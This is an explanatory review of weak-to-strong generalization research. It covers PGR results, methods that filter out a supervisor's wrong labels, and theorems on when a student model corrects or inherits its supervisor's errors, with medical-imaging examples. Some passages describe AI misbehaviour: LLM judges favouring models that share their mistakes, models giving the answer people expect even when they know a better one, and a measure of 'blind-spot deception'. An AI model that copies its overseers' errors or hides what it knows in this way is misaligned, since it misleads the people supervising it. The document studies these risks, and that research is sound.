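If one model is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of questions. If they agree on 81%, their similarity is (0.81 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are and, when there are more than two options, whether they choose the same wrong one.

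The researchers paired four small supervisor models with three larger students on 15 language tasks and trained the students using the confidence loss. Students gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisors before training (correlation −0.85). The correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, so most of the original correlation reflects how much more accurate the supervisor was to begin with. The weaker correlation is still statistically significant, but it does not show that reducing similarity would increase the gain.

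The supervisors here were more accurate on average than the untrained students (79.2% versus 75.1%), unlike a beginner teaching an expert. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students' accuracy to 82.5%, while training on correct labels raised it to 86.3%. These averages give a PGR of 0.46.

Goel and colleagues also separated the test questions by which models had answered them correctly. When the supervisor was wrong but the student trained on correct labels was right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it was drawing on something besides the supervisor's answers. When the supervisor was right but the student trained on correct labels was wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the supervisor passed on knowledge the student lacked. Some of these correct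 answers could also be due to chance differences between training runs, which can change a model's answers when its confidence is low.

Using several AI supervisors may offer less protection than expected. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models from early 2025 or before on two sets of difficult questions. They found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers.

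Shared mistakes can also bias the scoring of models. When language models judged other models' written answers, they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A panel of radiologists used as the reference standard can likewise favour models that share its mistakes.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a student model that learns how much weight to give each of several weak models. The student usually gave the most weight to the best one without being told which it was. This helps when supervisors differ in quality, but it helps less when they all make the same mistake, because disagreements between supervisors do not reveal an error they share, as Li and Cai show.

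### Removing the wrong labels

Several newer methods are designed to identify the supervisor's mistakes before the student learns them. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a network that uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict which labels are correct, and keeps only those labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Lang, Huang and Li train a classifier to recognise questions the student can already answer, and use the student's own answers to those. Their method did better on three benchmarks than the alternatives they tested.

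Filtering can remove useful examples along with the mistakes. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that students copied many wrong labels in mathematics, but that discarding them could lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave students weak on hard ones. In imaging, the same filter might leave many obvious fractures and few faint ones. A two-stage method improved both the labels and the questions, and it raised PGR, to as much as 1 for some models.

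*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers supervisors whose errors depend on irrelevant features, such as a patient's demographic group or how an image was acquired. It proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. That may help if the student's confidence comes from its own knowledge, but a student can also be confident about a mistake it has copied.

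The largest reported improvement is in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. They had a small open model supervise a larger one in judging which chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents, which proposed ideas and ran their own experiments, then reached 0.97 within five days.

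One of the agents' methods scores each training example partly on how well the student's features predict the supervisor's label and whether similar examples have the same label. It keeps the higher-scoring half of the examples, and it reached a PGR of 0.75. This filter should remove scattered mistakes, but it would keep predictable ones, because similar examples would have the same wrong label. The method's success suggests that many of this supervisor's mistakes were hard to predict from the student's features.

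The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR score calculated from those labels. A hospital without biopsy results or later diagnoses could not run such a search. The best method also worked on other tasks, mathematics and computer code, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a commercial-scale model, the result improved by 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance.

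### When the supervisors are people

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may overstate how far a model can exceed human supervisors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human writing, as current models do. The students in their experiments had no such practice at predicting the small language models that supervised them. A model trained on human labels might therefore learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it could give a better one.

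Larger students copied less in their experiments, but this may not continue when the supervisors are people. A more capable model may know more correct answers, but it may also recognise more precisely where people go wrong. The test that put the supervisor's answer in the question shows how little a student may gain when it can predict the supervisor perfectly, although no real student would find prediction that easy. Errors that many people share could be the easiest to predict because they appear often in what people write.

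In a test reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five human annotators judged from blog posts whether the writer was a man or a woman, and were right 60% of the time on the test posts. A method that used no human labels reached about 80%, the same as training on correct labels. Showing the model examples labelled by the annotators did not bring out its full ability.

The annotators had labelled only 48 of those examples, and 53.8% of their labels were correct, so the labels contained little information. The experiment shows that a model can outperform the people who label its data, but it doesn't show which of their mistakes the model would copy from a larger set.

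A model can do without human labels only if it has already learned the right concept of the task. In another test, the researchers deliberately made the label-free method fail by defining a good poem as one that mentioned the sun. Nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule. In imaging, readers' labels show the model which finding to look for, even when some of the labels are wrong.

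The skin lesion experiment comes closer to testing shared human error. If the dermatologists' majority vote is the supervisor and the biopsy-trained network is the ceiling, the PGR is (64.2 − 65.1) / (73.8 − 65.1), or about −0.1, so the network trained on the votes recovered none of the gap.

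## Which supervisor errors can a student provably correct?

Theorists have proved that a student can correct errors it has no way to represent. Under stronger assumptions, it can also correct errors that lie among similar examples with correct labels. None of the proofs covers a subtle finding that most readers miss in every similar image. A student that learned to recognise the finding before training on reader labels may keep that ability, but no theorem guarantees that it will report the finding.

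### Errors that the student cannot express

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied models that predict a quantity, such as a tumour's volume, and scored them by average squared error. They call the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's the misfit. Their main theorem is

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

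The theorem assumes that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds for a network if training changes only the weights in its final sum of features. The correct function must also be in the set, and training must find the member of the set closest to the supervisor's function, which requires unlimited data. The supervisor can be any function.

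To see why the theorem holds, write w for the supervisor's prediction, s for the student's and t for the truth. For every image,

(w − t)² = (w − s)² + (s − t)² + 2(w − s)(s − t)

Averaged over images, the left side is the supervisor's error, and the first two terms on the right are the misfit and the student's error. The inequality follows if the last term is not negative on average. If it were negative, a small step from s towards t would bring the student closer to w, and convexity would keep that step inside the set. But s is already the closest member of the set to w, so the average cannot be negative.

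If the student's set is linear, the last term is zero and the inequality becomes an equality. Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.25, made up of 0.15 that the student can express and 0.10 that it cannot. The closest match to the supervisor reproduces the first part in full and leaves out the second, so the misfit is 0.10 and the student's error is 0.15.

The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example, in which readers report 800 plain cases 90% of the time and 150 subtle ones 30% of the time. The correct score for all 950 images is 1, so the readers' average has a squared error of 0.086. If the student's features detect disease but not how plain it is, the student has to give every image the same score, and the best choice is the average label, 0.805. Its error is then 0.038, which is the readers' error minus the misfit of 0.048, and at a threshold of one half it finds every subtle case.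 A student with a feature that separates subtle cases from plain ones can match the readers' average exactly, which makes its misfit zero and its error the same as theirs.

The second assumption is therefore hard to satisfy for a subtle finding. To represent the truth, the student needs features that distinguish the subtle cases from similar-looking healthy images. If those features also separate the subtle cases from other diseased images, the student can represent the readers' error too, and will copy it.

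Reader noise falls mostly in the part that the student cannot express, because slips and habits are unrelated to the image when chance decides who reads it. With limited data, the student still learns some of the noise. In a linear model, this increases the mean squared error by roughly the noise variance times the number of features, divided by the number of images. For the 4 ml of reader noise in the tumour example and a student with 100 features, the resulting root-mean-square error is about 1.3 ml after 1,000 images and 0.4 ml after 10,000. A shared error of 3 ml that the student can express stays at 3 ml however many images are used. A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues allows for limited data and for a truth slightly outside the student's set. It adds error terms that shrink as the data grow and the student's features improve.

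### What the misfit can and cannot reveal

In simulations, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. The pattern held when they predicted properties of molecules, such as solubility, with a large pretrained network as the student and much smaller ones as supervisors. They suggest subtracting each student's misfit from its supervisor's error and choosing the student with the smallest result. This method picked the best of eight students on a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The students' real errors, which were about 1.1, were 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the subtraction gave, so the extra terms were not negligible.

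Misfit can reflect a loss of accuracy instead of a gain. When the researchers swapped the two models, so that the less capable one learned from the more capable one, the misfit matched the accuracy that the student lost. The same happened without a swap when both models had little pretraining data, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one.

A developer can measure misfit without any correct labels, but a misfit of 0.10 could then mean that the student has removed error or added it. Nor does misfit show how much error remains. In the linear example, it would still be 0.10 if the expressible part of the supervisor's error were 1.5 instead of 0.15.

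These theorems leave out yes-or-no findings, where training usually minimises cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the inequality to a family of measures called Bregman divergences. Each comes from a bowl-shaped curve φ:

D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − φ′(y)(x − y)

With φ(x) = x², the divergence is (x − y)², the squared error. Another choice of φ gives the one that underlies cross-entropy. Most sets of real classifiers are not convex, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju also consider weighted averages of k students. Their inequality then has an extra error term that vanishes as k grows.

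### Averaging over the supervisors that might have been

A supervisor's errors depend partly on chance, such as which examples it happened to learn from. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, use this to drop two of the earlier assumptions. The student's functions no longer have to form a convex set, and the truth no longer has to be among them. In exchange, the result concerns average errors over many repetitions of the whole procedure, not the error of one particular student:

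average student error ≤ average supervisor error − average misfit + ε

The remainder ε depends on how far the student is from the average of all the supervisors that could have produced it, called the posterior mean teacher. If the student matches this average, ε is zero.

Suppose that a tumour's true volume is 30 ml, and that four equally likely supervisors would have measured it as 22, 25, 29 and 32 ml. Their average squared error is 23.5 ml². If all four would have led to the same student, and that student predicts their mean of 27 ml, its squared error is 9 ml². The difference of 14.5 ml² is the variance among the supervisors' measurements. The student keeps their average underestimate of 3 ml. If each supervisor had instead led to a student that copied it exactly, each student could have come from only one supervisor, and none of the error would have cancelled.

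Xu and colleagues prove that, in one linear setting, a student that learns from one supervisor can approach an average over several. The supervisor is a weighted sum of inputs with partly random weights. The student is a network with a very large fixed hidden layer, trained on fewer examples than there are inputs. As the hidden layer grows, ε goes to zero and the misfit approaches B(1 − γ), where B is the variance of the supervisor's weights and γ is the number of training examples divided by the number of inputs. With 60 examples for every 100 inputs, the student's error ends up 0.4B lower than the supervisor's.

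In this setting, a larger student can improve on its supervisor more easily, but its gain falls towards that minimum value as it grows. The example is also favourable, because its assumptions make whatever the possible supervisors have in common negligible compared with their random differences, so their predictions contain little except variance to remove.

The researchers then tested averaging by training the same small language model on separate portions of a dataset of product reviews, which gave them several weak supervisors. They trained larger models, the students, on either one supervisor's labels or the combined labels. Combining the labels lowered the students' loss mainly by reducing variance, while using larger students lowered it mainly by reducing bias, the error that remains after averaging over repeated training. Bias was much larger than variance, so combining supervisors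 mainly reduced the smaller part of the error, as one would expect when the supervisors all start from the same pretrained model and probably share many of its errors.

The proof about large students does not explain why their bias fell. Pretraining is a likely reason, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover how pretraining affects what a student learns.

For a subtle finding, the possible supervisors are the readers who might have labelled the image. Their labels average 0.3 and the correct score is 1, so the bias is 0.7.

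One of the paper's practical suggestions could make matters worse for such cases. Xu and colleagues recommend reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the label and the prediction in the loss, when the supervisor is unsure. In their tests it kept students accurate even after they had compressed the supervisor's scores almost to 50%, while ordinary cross-entropy failed quickly. Losses that combine the two did best, or tied for best, in all twelve pairings of supervisor and student on two preference datasets, beating ordinary cross-entropy by between 0.05 and 3.2 percentage points. But for a supervisor's score of 0.3 and a student's score of p, the reverse loss is

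−p log 0.3 − (1 − p) log 0.7

This is linear in p and lowest at p = 0. The student learns to score the image 0 instead of 0.3, so lowering the threshold can no longer recover the subtle cases.

### When correct labels surround the wrong ones

A student can remove some errors that are not random, as well as variance. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) consider such errors in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A student can correct a supervisor's mistake if the example has many correctly labelled neighbours. Neighbours are examples that should get the same label, such as two paraphrases of a sentence. If the student gives neighbours the same label, it cannot copy the mistake without also getting the correctly labelled neighbours wrong, which would raise its training loss.

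The theorem applies separately to each group of examples that share a correct label. The supervisor must mislabel less than half of each group, and the student must fit the supervisor's labels reasonably well and treat most examples the same way as their neighbours. The correct and incorrect labels must also be well mixed, meaning that any large share of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among at least c times that share of the mislabelled ones. If c is 0.8, any half of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among at least 40% of the mislabelled ones.

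For a student that always treats neighbours alike, the bound is

student's error ≤ disagreement with the supervisor + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the supervisor's error rate in the group. Suppose that α is 20% and that the student disagrees with 20% of the labels. If c is 0.9, the student is wrong at most 13% of the time, so it must have improved on the supervisor. If c is 0.5, the bound is 25%, which guarantees no improvement.

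Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, with a crude supervisor. It called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier that used features from a pretrained language model. They estimated c by generating paraphrases. The student errors reported are the worst of five training runs.

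| Reviews | c | Supervisor's error | Bound on the student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. The bounds in the table come from a tighter version of the formula. The estimates of c are less reliable than the error rates because the researchers had no practical way to find the worst-mixed set of examples exactly and searched for it by trial and error.

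The student's features mattered as much as the labels. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counted words could reproduce the supervisor perfectly by giving all the weight to "incredible" and "horrible". The student with pretrained features also classified reviews that contained neither word, and its error rates on these were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones.

The conditions can be unfavourable for medical images even when α is low. Among the 1,000 diseased images in the earlier example, a large panel's majority vote is wrong about the 150 subtle cases and the 50 practically invisible ones, so α is 20%, well below one half. But if readers miss the finding in every similar image, a subtle case's neighbours are other subtle cases with the same wrong label. Few plain cases then have any mislabelled neighbours, so c is close to zero, and with 20% disagreement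 the bound is about 40%, twice the supervisor's error rate. Treating the subtle cases as a separate group doesn't help, because the majority vote is wrong about all of them.

Some findings vary gradually from obvious to subtle. Fractures, for example, range from clear breaks to hairlines. A student might extend the correct label from the obvious cases to the more visible of the subtle ones. It can't extend the label to every case, though, because the faintest fractures may look more like normal bone than like a clear break.

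### Better penalties and features from pretraining

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses three ways a student can outperform its supervisor. The first two involve ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features while penalising large weights to keep the model from fitting noise.

A supervisor with too small a penalty fits some of the noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can correct part of the resulting error. Suppose the correct weights vary around zero with a variance of 1, and the supervisor's weights equal the correct ones plus random errors with a variance of 0.5. Shrinking each of the supervisor's weights by a third reduces the average squared error from 0.5 to 0.33. Moniri and Hassani prove that a student using ordinary ridge regression can outperform its supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty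 is below its best value, which is the noise variance times the number of features divided by the number of examples (0.25 for a noise variance of 1, 500 features and 2,000 examples). When the penalty is below that value, a student with more examples than features can always improve on the supervisor by using a small enough penalty, while a student with fewer examples than features needs a penalty within a certain range and sometimes cannot improve at all.

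Readers who overlook a sign make the opposite error by giving it too little weight. If the correct weight is 1 and readers give it 0.3, a student that shrinks every weight by a third gives it 0.2.

With the second mechanism, a student can outperform even a supervisor whose penalty is optimally tuned. The student penalises some combination of features less than the others because it learned in pretraining that this combination tends to matter. In simulations, the student beat such a supervisor when the favoured combination was closely aligned with the correct one, but never when the alignment was poor.

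This requires the supervisor's labels to contain some of the signal the student is meant to preserve. In the theory they always do, because the supervisor learned from correct labels with random noise added. Readers' labels may contain none of it if readers overlook the one detail that separates subtle cases from harmless lookalikes. Their labels then don't depend on that detail, so a lighter penalty on it would not help.

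The third mechanism comes closest to explaining how a student could correct its supervisor's errors on subtle findings. The function to be learned has an easy part and a hard part, each depending on a different combination of inputs. Moniri and Hassani compare the easy part to the vocabulary of a new language, which is simple but specific to the task, and the hard part to logical reasoning, which is difficult but useful across tasks. The supervisor can learn only the easy part from its data. Pretraining on other tasks has already given the student internal features that respond to the hard part. After one training step on the supervisor's labels, the student's features respond to both parts.

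The theorem is about the student's features, not its accuracy. It assumes the student's final weights are kept fixed, so it does not show that the student would make good use of both parts. Fitting those weights to the supervisor's labels would give no signal for weighting the hard part properly, because the labels do not reflect it. Refitting them on a small trusted set could help, much as refitting the final step with correct labels improved the students of Burns and colleagues.

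An imaging model might have such features for faint fractures if, for example, it had learned to predict CT results from X-rays before training on any radiologist's labels. Moniri and Hassani also warn that long training on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget the hard part. The danger may be greater with readers, who label the subtle cases normal 70% of the time instead of leaving them unlabelled.

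### Blind spots set a ceiling

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, calculate how much a student loses when its supervisor has a blind spot, meaning a part of the truth that the supervisor's features do not capture. They study linear models that use different sets of features. If the student can represent any of the blind spot, training on the supervisor's labels leaves it with an error that correct labels would not have caused, and more data does not reduce this error.

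Suppose a tumour's correct risk score is twice its size plus its texture, with both features uncorrelated and scaled to a variance of 1. A supervisor that cannot see texture does best by predicting twice the size. A student that sees both features learns the same rule, because the labels don't vary with texture. The supervisor and the student both have an average squared error of 1, while a student with correct labels would have none, so the performance gap recovered is zero. If the supervisor gave texture a weight of 0.3, the student would learn that weight too, and both errors would be 0.49.

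A student can, however, learn most of the signal and avoid much of the supervisor's random error if it stops training at the right time. In the kind of training that Wu and colleagues analyse, the student first learns the combinations of features that vary most from example to example. It inherits the supervisor's random error in full in these combinations, but very little of it in those it has not yet learned. In the researchers' simulation, the student's error was lowest partway through training.

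Under two assumptions, a student given enough examples provably beats its supervisor, and with the best stopping point its performance gap recovered (PGR) approaches 1 as the supervisor's own training set grows. The first assumption is that neither model has a blind spot, and the second is that the truth depends only on a limited number of the feature combinations that vary most. A finding that readers overlook violates the first. It may also violate the second, since a faint sign on a few images adds little to the variation among images, and a student that stops training early to avoid noise could stop before learning it.

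### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, look for errors that the student adds. They prove a bound that holds without assumptions about which functions the student can learn:

student's error ≤ (√supervisor's error + √misfit)²

Here, a larger misfit raises the limit on the student's error instead of lowering it. With the earlier figures of 0.25 for the supervisor's error and 0.10 for the misfit, the limit is 0.67, compared with 0.15 under the theorem of Charikar and colleagues. That theorem's lower limit therefore depends mostly on its assumptions about the student.

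Osooli and colleagues ran experiments on two collections of paired chatbot answers in which people had marked the better answer in each pair. They trained the weak and strong models each either by imitation of the preferred answers or by reinforcement learning, and tried all four combinations.

They then measured "blind-spot deception", the share of the student's errors in which the student is confidently wrong while the supervisor is close to undecided. The measure does not require any intent to mislead. With a margin of 0.1, an error counts if the student scores the better answer below 0.4 and the supervisor scores it between 0.4 and 0.6. Of the quantities they compared, the variance of the student's scores was most strongly associated with this measure. How closely the student's scores moved with the supervisor's was less strongly associated with it.

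They suggest that high variance could serve as an early warning. Part of the association may be arithmetic, because a student whose scores spread further from 0.5 will be confident more often, including when it is wrong.

The measure cannot detect inherited errors. It counts an error only if the student's score lies below the range that must contain the supervisor's score, so a student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a blind-spot deception of zero, however many findings both missed.
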